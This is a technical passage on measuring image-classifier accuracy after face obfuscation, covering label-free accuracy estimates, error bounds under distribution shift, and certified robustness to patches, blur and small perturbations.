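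```
drop           = b − c
standard error = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )
```

Suppose 6.0% of 50,000 images are classified correctly only before obfuscation and 5.3% only after. Accuracy then drops by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.11295 / 50,000), or 0.15 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.4 to 1.0 points.

Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images would give a standard error of about 0.27 points for networks that are right 75% of the time. Pairing is more precise because most images are easy or hard for both networks and cancel out. The formula doesn't apply to average precision, which is not an average over images. For detectors, researchers can draw many random samples of the test images with replacement, recompute both scores on each sample, and measure how much the difference varies.

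### Variation between training runs

The paired standard error applies only to the two networks compared and doesn't account for how much the result could vary with another pair of training runs.

Yang and colleagues average ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy over three runs, with a standard error of 0.2 points for clean images and 0.1 for blurred ones. The standard deviation of a single run is √3 times as large, about 0.35 and 0.17 points. The difference between one clean run and one blurred run then has a standard error of about √(0.35² + 0.17²), or 0.39 points, about as large as the 0.4-point loss they found. Averaging three runs of each reduces it to 0.22 points. A 95% interval should still extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of two, because three runs of each give only a rough estimate of the variation.

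The evidence from all 15 networks together is much stronger. If blurring had no effect and each network were equally likely to gain or lose accuracy, the chance of all 15 losing accuracy would be about 1 in 33,000. This calculation accounts only for variation in training, because all the networks were tested on the same images.

These figures also help interpret Meta's results, which came from single runs. Its ResNet-50 lost 0.38 points more with blurring than with 1 × 1 pixelation, which is about one standard error for single runs, so the two operators can't be ranked. The 2.11-point loss on CIFAR-100 is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. If a fifth of the answers on the 10,000 test images changed between right and wrong, the standard error from that choice would be only 0.45 points. The loss is either real or due to variation between training runs, and distinguishing the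 two would require repeated training.

### Results for a single class

Results by class can show large losses, such as those on harmonicas and masks, but they are much less precise than overall accuracy. If the model's answers on 20% of an ImageNet class's 50 test images switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.20 / 50), or 6 points. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would then appear to change by more than 12 points even if obfuscation had no effect.

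Averaging over many networks makes the result for a class only somewhat more reliable, because every network is tested on the same 50 photographs. One of two similar classes can also gain top-1 accuracy while the other loses it, as happened with Eskimo dogs and huskies, so researchers should check large changes against top-5 accuracy.

Proving that every class meets a target takes still more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed for systems that answer only when they are confident, and the same arithmetic applies to classes of test images. Suppose the target is 90% accuracy, the true accuracy is 95%, and the chance of wrongly approving any class must stay below 5%. A single class then needs 179 labelled examples to have an 80% chance of passing. With fifty classes, each needs 450. If the true accuracy is only 91%, each of the fifty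 needs 13,407.

### Reweighting labelled images

A company may have labelled images from its own tests but only unlabelled ones from its customers. It can estimate accuracy on the customers' images by importance weighting, which weights each labelled image by the frequency of such images among the customers' images divided by their frequency in the test set. The estimate is the weighted accuracy on the labelled images.

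The retrained classifier of skiers and cyclists was right on 95% of images with a visible face and 80% of those with a black box. Of its test images, 17% had a box. If half of the customers' images have one, dividing each group's share of the customers' images by its share of the test images gives weights of 0.50 / 0.83 = 0.60 for visible faces and 0.50 / 0.17 = 2.94 for boxes. Applying these weights lowers the estimated accuracy from 92.45% to 87.5%, which is correct.

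*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods that reweight test images commonly assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. The test set must also include every kind of image that occurs in use, so reweighting clean images cannot show how a classifier handles images with black boxes.

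Undetectable replacements violate the first assumption. If the customers' images contain the synthetic faces of the earlier example, the accuracy of the classifier that relies on goggles drops from 95% to 87.35%. Weighting by goggles and background gives an estimate of 94.3%, because the only visible change is that goggles and snow appear together slightly less often.

The frequencies are hard to estimate over all the features of a real photograph, so some methods calculate weights for broad groups of images instead. The comparisons described below do not include importance weighting, so they don't show how its typical error compares with those of the other methods.

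### Counting confident predictions

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy, but modern networks are usually overconfident. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence. This method sets a threshold so that the share of labelled images with confidence above it equals the accuracy on those images. It then estimates accuracy on unlabelled images as the share of them with confidence above the same threshold.

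For example, suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten labelled images, and its confidences on them and on ten unlabelled blurred images are

```
labelled:  0.99 0.97 0.95 0.93 0.90 0.85 0.80 0.70 | 0.60 0.45
blurred:   0.96 0.91 0.88 0.79 0.72 0.66 | 0.61 0.55 0.48 0.40
```

Eight labelled images are above a threshold of 0.65, as required, though they need not be the eight that the classifier got right. Six blurred images are above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%, while average confidence gives 70%.

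ATC assumes that the share of confident predictions still equals the accuracy after the shift, so it fails when a network is confidently wrong. If a network that learned the grey-patch rule is just as confident on clean images, ATC estimates 100% accuracy, but the network is right only half the time.

Uneven class sizes are another problem, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Across 197 shifts, including artificial distortions of CIFAR images and skin photographs from other hospitals, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. First rescaling the confidences to match the accuracy in each class reduced it further, to 2.93. But when the test images came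 only from the two rarest of ten classes, methods with class-specific settings still had an average error of 21.7 points, compared with 27.0 without them.

The method also estimates how well a model outlines objects, which matters because most label-free methods are only for classifiers.

### Blurred images and predictions that collapse

Obfuscation can push a network towards predicting a few classes, as when black squares made ImageNet networks predict crossword puzzles, and confidence alone may not reveal this. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve label-free scores and found that those combining confidence with the variety of the predicted classes were generally the most reliable.

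The nuclear norm was the best overall. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of predicted probabilities, with a row for each image and a column for each class. The singular values measure the table's independent patterns. With two images and two classes, the scaled score is 1 if the network confidently chooses a different class for each image, 0.71 if it confidently chooses the same class for both, and 0.5 if it gives every class a probability of 50%.

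In one test, Deng and colleagues ranked many models by each score and compared each ranking with the models' true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Score | ImageNet, strongest blur | CIFAR-10, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| average confidence | 0.816 | 0.049 |
| ATC | 0.937 | 0.220 |
| nuclear norm | 0.961 | 0.939 |

They also followed single models across differently distorted test sets. One set of distortions imitated depth, for example by blurring only near or only distant objects. This was the closest of these tests to partial obfuscation. ATC tracked accuracy slightly better there than the nuclear norm did. Neither test hid selected regions such as faces.

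Although the nuclear norm correlates highly with accuracy, a developer needs labelled test sets with other distortions to convert it into an accuracy in percent, and has to assume that the new images follow the same trend. The score is also less reliable when some classes are much rarer than others, because a network should then predict some classes more often.

Another approach compares the predictions with the mix of labels the developer expects. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of labels in the training data. Most of its estimates were off by less than 10 points. As the predictions drifted away from that mix, its errors grew less than those of estimates based on average confidence. These tests used radar signals instead of photographs.

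### Agreement between networks

Two networks can be compared on unlabelled images by counting how often they give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that this agreement often changes under a shift in the same way as accuracy. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on labelled images.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the labelled images and on the new, unlabelled ones.
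3. Apply the probit function to each share. This converts a probability into the matching point on a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts agreement on the new images from agreement on the labelled ones.
5. Use the same line to predict each network's accuracy on the new images.

On CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clean pictures is at 1.645 on the probit scale, so its estimated value on foggy pictures is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate is about one percentage point too high.

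A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table lists the average errors of this version and ATC, in percentage points. R² measures how closely the agreement points fit a line, and is 1 when they lie exactly on it.

| New images | Fit of the agreement line | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
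| ImageNetV2 (a new ImageNet test set) | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| tissue from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Even the good results are not precise enough to measure a 0.7-point loss from blurring faces, but they could reveal the much larger losses from heavily blurring the whole image.

Developers can check the method's fit without labels. In the last two rows, the points are scattered, so developers would know not to trust the estimate. The method needs at least three networks, but these can be copies of one network saved at different stages of training. With such copies, the error was 2.19 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

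The method assumes that the accuracy line matches the agreement line, which Baek and colleagues observed only for neural networks. It can fail if all the networks share the same mistake. In the grey-patch example, they would all answer "no person" on every clean image and agree completely while being wrong half the time. ("Assumptions about the shift that fail in practice" covers cases in which accuracy on familiar and new images diverges.)

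### A bound from a critic

Developers who need a cautious figure may prefer an upper bound on the error. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) obtain one by training a second classifier, called a critic. The critic is a linear function of the first classifier's internal features or output scores. It is trained to agree with the first classifier on familiar images and disagree with it on the new ones. If the critic still can hardly disagree on the new images, the first classifier's error there is probably low.

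The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement on the new images minus its rate on the familiar ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

```
error on new images ≤ error on familiar images
                      + disagreement discrepancy
                      + √( (n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) )
```

Here n_S is the number of familiar, labelled images and n_T the number of new ones. Suppose there are 10,000 of each, δ is 0.01, and the classifier is wrong on 10% of the familiar images. If the critic disagrees on 2% of the familiar images and 17% of the new ones, the bound is 10 + (17 − 2) + 3.4 = 28.4%. With only 1,000 images of each kind, the last term would be 10.7 points.

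The bound assumes that the true labels do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. Apart from the sampling term, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so the support for it comes mainly from experiments. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image datasets. The "safe" columns show how often the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | Average error, points | Safe | Safe after domain-adversarial training |
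|---|---|---|---|
| average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| bound, critic uses output scores | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |

(The average errors exclude domain-adversarial training.)

ATC is closer on average but usually too optimistic. The bound is much less likely to underestimate the error, though it often overstates it. The bound is known to be less reliable after domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's internal features similar for familiar and new images. A critic that uses only those features then has difficulty differing from the network's predictions on one set but not the other. Training a network to represent blurred and clean images alike could cause the same problem.

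The bound works in the grey-patch example. A critic that predicts "person" whenever there is no patch disagrees with the network on half of the obfuscated images and all of the clean ones. The discrepancy is therefore 50 points, which equals the network's error on clean images. But the bound fails for the undetectable synthetic faces. The best critic predicts from the background and disagrees with the goggles rule on 23% of the clean images and 27.6% of the customers' images, a discrepancy of 4.6 points. Apart from the sampling term, the bound is 5 + 4.6 = 9.6%, which is below the true error of 12.65%.

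Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in the penalty originally used to train the critic. The penalty compares the critic's score for the first classifier's label with its average score for the other labels. Suppose a critic gives that label a score of 1 and the two others 3 and −3. It disagrees with the first classifier, because 3 is the highest score, but its penalty is 1.31. A critic that gives scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 agrees, yet its penalty is 0.74. Training can therefore favour the wrong critic and make the bound too low.

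Marchant and colleagues instead penalise only the probability that the critic gives to the first classifier's label. For the same two critics, the penalties become 0.13 and 0.44, so the one that disagrees is now favoured. They prove that, with more than two classes, the old penalty can fail even with unlimited data and theirs does not. The new penalty found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either penalty, the bound still failed more often than promised when δ was small. These tests included domain-adversarial networks, which may explain some of the failures.

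*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) requires a classifier to disagree with each rule in a chosen set, on the new images, no more often than that rule was wrong in training, plus a small tolerance. If one of the rules errs on 5% of the training images and 8% of the new ones, the classifier's error on the new images is at most 13% plus the tolerance. Developers can measure the disagreement without labels for the new images, but they need those labels to measure the rule's 8% error.

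### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a classifier is run on 1,000 unlabelled street photographs. In 100 of them it labels a white van "ambulance", and it is right on 810 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 91% in a city where such vans are ambulances and 81% in a city where they deliver parcels. The photographs and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cities, so any label-free method gives the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 5 percentage points in one of them.

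More unlabelled photographs would not help, because they would show more vans but not what the vans are for. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a classifier's accuracy on new images is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for them.

### Adding a few labels

Labelling a small random sample of the new images removes much of this uncertainty. Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with the unlabelled images. Suppose average confidence is 80% on 10,000 unlabelled images, while on 200 labelled ones it is 82% and accuracy is 74%. Confidence is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected accuracy estimate is 72%. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 labels alone if confidence is a good guide to which predictions are right. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary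 Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to other metrics for two-class problems, including AUC, and to covariate shift.

Even without this correction, an accuracy of about 75% estimated from 400 randomly chosen labeled images has a standard error of 2.2 points. That sample is large enough to detect 12-point errors like ATC's on the tissue and wildlife images, but far too small to detect a loss of 0.7 points.

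## Guarantees for a single altered image

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives a particular photograph the same label after every change in a stated set, for example every change confined to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. An estimate of average accuracy, however precise, cannot show whether obfuscation would change the prediction for that photograph.

### What a certificate proves

Developers need a certificate only when they don't know exactly how an image will change. If they know the mask and the operator, they can alter the image themselves and run the classifier. They can also test every possible position of a black square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, since there are only 193 × 193 = 37,249. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that giving all hidden pixels the same value greatly limits the possible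 changes and makes verification easier. If each pixel in the square can take any colour, there are too many versions to test, so a guarantee for all of them requires a proof.

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a certificate for every prediction, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the prediction is both correct and certified. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes this as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The true accuracy under attack may be much higher, because most methods sometimes fail to certify a stable prediction.

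Certificates also apply to a model that is already trained. They cover changes to a test image, so they cannot show what the model would have learned if its training images had not been obfuscated.

Many certificates can be computed from either the original image or the altered one. Suppose a developer has only the released photograph, with a blurred face, and proves that no change within the face region can alter the classifier's label. The original photograph differs from the released one only in that region, so the classifier would give it the same label.

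### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for small changes anywhere in the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, measure the size of a change by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The values run from 0 to 1. The method works with any network:

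1. Train the network on pictures with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation s.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the test picture and note the most common label, A.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and calculate pA, a cautious lower bound on A's share of the votes.
4. If pA is above 50%, predict A and calculate the certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The prediction stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

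```
R = (s / 2) × (F(pA) − F(pB))
```

Here pB is an upper bound on the vote share of the runner-up, and F is the inverse normal distribution function, the probit function used earlier to compare networks. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which is always a valid upper bound.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original picture with noisy copies of the altered one. The first set follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the original picture. The second follows the same distribution, shifted by a distance d, the norm of the change. Only the vote shares among copies of the original are known, so the proof assumes the network with those shares that would do worst on copies of the altered picture.

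That network gives label A to the points furthest from the direction of the shift, since these become rarest in the shifted cloud. In units of s, A's region ends at F(pA) as measured from the centre of the first cloud, but at F(pA) − d/s as measured from the centre of the second. The runner-up gains most if its region lies on the opposite side, where the shift raises F(pB) to F(pB) + d/s. Label A therefore stays ahead as long as

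```
F(pA) − d/s  >  F(pB) + d/s
```

Solving for d gives the formula for R.

For example, suppose s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then F(pA) is 1.28 and F(pB) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The certified radius is far too small to cover a hidden face. If masking a 50 by 50 pixel region changes each of its 7,500 colour values by 0.3, the norm of the change is 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26, which is 40 times the radius. The certificate would cover the same change to one pixel, but not to two. Light blur on a small face also exceeds the radius, since changing every colour value in a 20 by 20 pixel region by 0.05 gives a norm of 1.7.

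More noise would not solve the problem. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, pA is only 99.993% at the confidence level that Cohen and colleagues use, and the radius is about 3.8 times s. A radius of 26 would need s to be at least 6.8, nearly seven times the full range from black to white. Accuracy already falls steeply with much less noise, as their ImageNet results with a ResNet-50 show:

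| Certified radius | Noise level s | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on clean images, so even the smallest radius in the table lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute on the hardware of the time.

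### Newer certificates for small changes

Removing the noise before classification greatly improves certified accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then used an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71% without retraining.

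Three papers from 2025 refine this approach. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* starts from a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. Denoised pictures still differ slightly from real ones, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* makes the classifier robust to this difference, which gives better certificates. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* chooses the noise level separately for each picture, which eases the trade-off between accuracy and radius. The proof remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region.

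Another approach limits how quickly the network's score can change as the image changes. In a two-class network, the score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. If a change of norm d can move the score by at most K × d, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, then the predicted label stays the same within a radius of |f(x)| / K around the image. A score of 0.8 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.8. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) interprets this radius as a lower bound on the distance from the image to the nearest point where the label changes.

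Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K, but it is usually much too large. Ten layers that could each double a difference give K = 1,024, even if no real picture causes all ten to do so. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore build a network largely from operations that preserve distances exactly, which keeps K at 1. Certification needs no random votes, so it has no sampling error. They scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 improved by up to 8 points over those networks.

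Some recent results use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the voting with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near each picture. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, while the best earlier method in its comparison reaches 29.2%. Masking out the region in the example produces a change with an L1 norm of 7,500 × 0.3 = 2,250, so this certificate would not cover it either.

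### Voting over vertical bands

A useful certificate for hidden faces has to allow any change inside a small region, however large. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, achieve this by making most of the votes independent of the region:

1. Make a copy of the picture that shows only one vertical band and blanks out everything else.
2. Repeat this for a band starting at every column. Bands that reach the right edge continue at the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 copies.
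3. Classify each copy with a network trained on such bands.
4. Predict the label with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 bands of width b. A 32-pixel patch can therefore touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands of width 19. If the patch occupies columns 101 to 132, for instance, it touches every band that starts between columns 83 and 132.

In the worst case, the patch moves all 50 votes it can affect from the winning label to the runner-up. This reduces the lead by 100, so a lead above 100 is safe. If "violin" has 150 votes and "cello" has 40, the worst possible result is 100 to 90, and "violin" still wins. With 140 votes to 50, a patch could turn the result into 90 to 100. The method counts the vote from every band, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

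The proof does not depend on what the patch contains, so one certificate covers blur, pixelation, masking-out, a synthetic face and even a pattern designed to mislead the network. It does not depend on the patch's height either, because making a patch taller does not change which vertical bands it overlaps. The certificate in the example therefore covers a strip from the top of the picture to the bottom, enough to hide the whole body of a distant pedestrian.

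Width is a much stricter limit. A face 60 pixels wide touches 78 bands, so the winning label must lead by more than 156 of the 224 votes. For a face wider than 93 pixels, even a unanimous vote does not give a guarantee.

Several faces in one image cause the same difficulty. Two separate 32-pixel faces can touch 100 bands and require a lead above 200, while three can touch 150 and make certification impossible. Yang and colleagues' counts imply that ImageNet pictures with faces contain 2.3 on average, though many of these faces are smaller than 32 pixels. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection for medical images, where artefacts may be irregular or spread over several regions.

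The method also requires a network that can recognise objects from about 8% of the image. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi reached 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues improved these results by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, which can skip the blank parts of each copy. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on pictures reduced to a random 19-pixel band. The table gives ImageNet results for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. ViT-S is a small transformer and ViT-B is a larger one.

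| Network | Clean accuracy without protection | Clean accuracy with band voting | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B, tested with 37-pixel bands | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% |

Wider bands raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and hardly affected certified accuracy. The patch can touch 68 bands instead of 50, but the network correctly classifies more of the bands the patch does not touch.

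Using only every tenth band made ViT-B about ten times faster. Clean accuracy fell by 1 percentage point and certified accuracy by 1.4, so most of the 224 votes are nearly redundant.

### Hiding the patch with masks

Band voting discards most of the picture in every copy. Masking methods instead cover one region at a time, each slightly larger than the patch, and leave the rest visible. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this in two rounds, without needing the patch's location.

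The masks must overlap enough that any possible patch fits entirely inside at least one of them. With masks 96 pixels wide and patches 32 pixels wide, neighbouring masks can start 64 pixels apart. A 224-by-224-pixel image then needs three masks along each side, or nine in total.

In the first round, the classifier labels copies of the picture, each with a different mask applied. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. Otherwise, *PatchCleanser* takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and tries every mask as a second mask on it. If a copy's label stays the same under every second mask, that label is the answer. If no such copy keeps its label, the answer is the majority label.

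The method can certify a picture if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. If someone then adds a patch, the mask that covers it yields the correct label, and adding any second mask doesn't change that label. The method rejects a wrong minority label because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends this approach to pictures with several correct labels.

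Checking all pairs is slow. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that k different masks cover each possible patch. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the picture, the paper reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy, versus 82.4% and 64.9% for *PatchCleanser*.

The 75.5% figure should be treated with some caution because the voting rule in their overview appears to have a gap. When the labels disagree, the rule chooses a label with exactly k votes, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose there are 49 masks, four of which cover the patch, so k is four. If an attacker causes 44 of the other 45 copies to be misclassified, the correct label has five votes, and the rule would return the wrong label.

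*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reaches 73.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet for 32-pixel patches, but its detection guarantee is weaker because the system may raise an alarm instead of recovering the correct label. An alarm can stop an attack, but it doesn't help a developer who needs a label for a photograph with a blurred face.

*MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already contain an adversarial patch. These are harder to certify than images with ordinary blur, because an attacker can design the patch to make the classifier's predictions differ across the masked copies.

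### Certificates for blur

A certificate for a simple family of changes can cover much larger changes than a general certificate can. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to one stronger blur. Blurring a picture with σ = 3 and then σ = 4 is the same as blurring it once with σ = 5, because the squares of σ add (3² + 4² = 5²).

The classifier takes a vote over copies of the image with different amounts of extra blur. For ImageNet, it draws σ² for each copy from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. If the image has already been blurred with σ = 6, every copy has a total σ² above 36. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, these copies have the same mix of blur strengths as the copies of the sharp image whose σ² exceeds 36.

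Such copies make up e^(−36/10), or 2.7%, of all copies of the sharp picture. In the worst case, all the wrong votes on the sharp picture come from these copies. The correct label then keeps its majority on the blurred picture only if less than half of these copies vote wrong, so it needs more than 98.6% of the votes on the sharp picture.

Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of ImageNet test pictures for every blur up to σ = 6. An ordinary network classified only 8.2% of pictures correctly when an attacker could choose the blur strength within this range. But accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74.4% to 59.2%. Doubling the mean of the exponential distribution lowered that accuracy to 53.2% and certified accuracy to 48.4%.

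This certificate can show that blurring a sharp picture will not change its label, but a developer who has only the blurred picture cannot use the certificate to determine the sharp picture's label.

It also applies to blur over the entire picture. When a publisher blurs only a face, a second blur mixes in sharp pixels from outside the mask, so the two blurs no longer add up exactly near the border. A similar proof could work if the publisher cut out the face, blurred it without using surrounding pixels and pasted it back. The softened border that Yang and colleagues used would break this condition. Pixelation does not add up either, but it has few possible block sizes, so a developer who knows the mask can test each one.

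### The cost in clean accuracy

The table compares how much clean accuracy each method loses on ImageNet. The methods' guarantees cover different kinds of image changes, so their certified accuracies cannot be used to rank them.

| Method | Change covered | Clean accuracy lost, points | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | any change with an L2 norm below 0.5 | about 9 | 49% |
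| Levine and Feizi | 42-pixel patch | about 30 | 13.9% |
| Salman and colleagues, ViT-B | 32-pixel patch | 8.6–12.5 | 38.2–38.3% |
| Li and colleagues | blur of the whole picture up to σ = 6 | 15.2 | 51.6% |
| Lyu and colleagues | patch covering 2% of the picture | close to 0 | 75.5% |

Band voting is poorly suited to ordinary face obfuscation because it lowers accuracy more than the obfuscation does. Hiding faces lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point on average, while band voting with ViT-B lowers accuracy on unaltered images by at least 8.6 points to protect against the worst possible patch. Its certified accuracy of 38% is a guaranteed minimum for any patch up to 32 pixels wide, and accuracy with blurred faces would normally be far higher.

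The loss of accuracy is easier to justify if someone might tamper with the images, or if a developer must prove that hiding a region did not affect a particular decision. Masking methods are the better choice then, because they lose little clean accuracy. All these percentages apply to the test images used. The section "Guarantees for a changed population of images" covers bounds on average accuracy when the mix of images changes.

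## Guarantees for a changed population of images

If a publisher alters a share p of the test images and the model stays the same, its accuracy can fall by at most p, because its predictions on the other images do not change. About 17% of ImageNet images contain a face, so hiding every face can lower a fixed network's accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues blurred the faces, networks trained on unblurred images lost only about 0.7 points of top-5 accuracy.

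The bound is loose because it allows for a model that classifies every altered image correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it. But no smaller bound holds for every model, because in the grey-patch example the publisher alters half of the images and the patch rule's accuracy differs by exactly 50 points between the obfuscated and clean versions.

### Three distances between populations

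Other bounds depend on how far apart the two populations are. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of a labelled image x in the old and new populations. Three common distances are

```
total variation:  TV = ½ × sum of |p(x) − q(x)|
Hellinger:        H  = √( ½ × sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² )
Wasserstein:      W  = smallest average distance between paired images
```

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any set of images. The images a model classifies correctly form one such set, so a fixed model's accuracy differs between the populations by at most TV. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the image frequencies and, like TV, ranges from 0 to 1.

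The Wasserstein distance W between two populations of images is the smallest average distance between paired images, over all ways of pairing one population with the other. One way is to pair each image with its own obfuscated version, so W is at most the average size of the alteration.

| Change | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| black boxes over faces in 17% of images | 0.17 | 0.41 | at most 4.4 |
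| a faint change to every image, with an L2 norm of 0.1 | up to 1 | up to 1 | at most 0.1 |
| images labelled "person" rise from 50% to 80% | 0.30 | 0.23 | infinite |

The first row uses the face from the previous section, where masking-out changed the picture by an L2 norm of 26. W is infinite in the last row because the version used here pairs only images with the same label. Total variation and Hellinger distance ignore the size of each alteration, so they suit large changes to a few images, while Wasserstein distance suits small changes to many images.

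### A bound for smoothed models

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound the accuracy of a smoothed model over every population within a given Wasserstein distance. Their model adds Gaussian noise to each picture and classifies a single noisy copy instead of taking a vote over many. If the noise has standard deviation s and the Wasserstein distance is at most w, then

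```
accuracy loss ≤ erf( w / (2√2 × s) ) = 2Φ( w / 2s ) − 1
```

Here erf is the error function and Φ is the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25 and w = 0.1, the bound is 2Φ(0.2) − 1 = 0.159, or about 16 points. A smoothed model with 80% accuracy therefore has at least 64% accuracy on every population within that distance.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take a picture and its altered version, a distance d apart. Their noisy copies follow two Gaussian distributions with centres d apart, and the total variation between these is 2Φ(d/2s) − 1.
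2. The model's chance of a correct answer can differ between the two pictures by at most that amount.
3. Average over all pairs. The curve 2Φ(d/2s) − 1 flattens as d grows, so its average over the pairs is no higher than its value at the average distance.

The last step makes the bound much looser when the obfuscation is partial. With black boxes on 17% of the images, the average distance is 4.4, and the formula allows a loss of 100 points. Averaging the curve over the individual pairs gives at most 17 points, because the other 83% of the images are unchanged. The average over pairs is never worse than the altered-share bound, so it is the better choice for a developer who knows which images will change.

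Kumar and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10. For some changes, they replaced pixel distance with a more suitable measure, such as the angle by which all hues in a picture rotate. For hue shifts, they smoothed by rotating the hues of every picture at random. A picture and its hue-shifted version produce the same mix of randomly rotated pictures, so the guarantee does not weaken as the shift grows. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.

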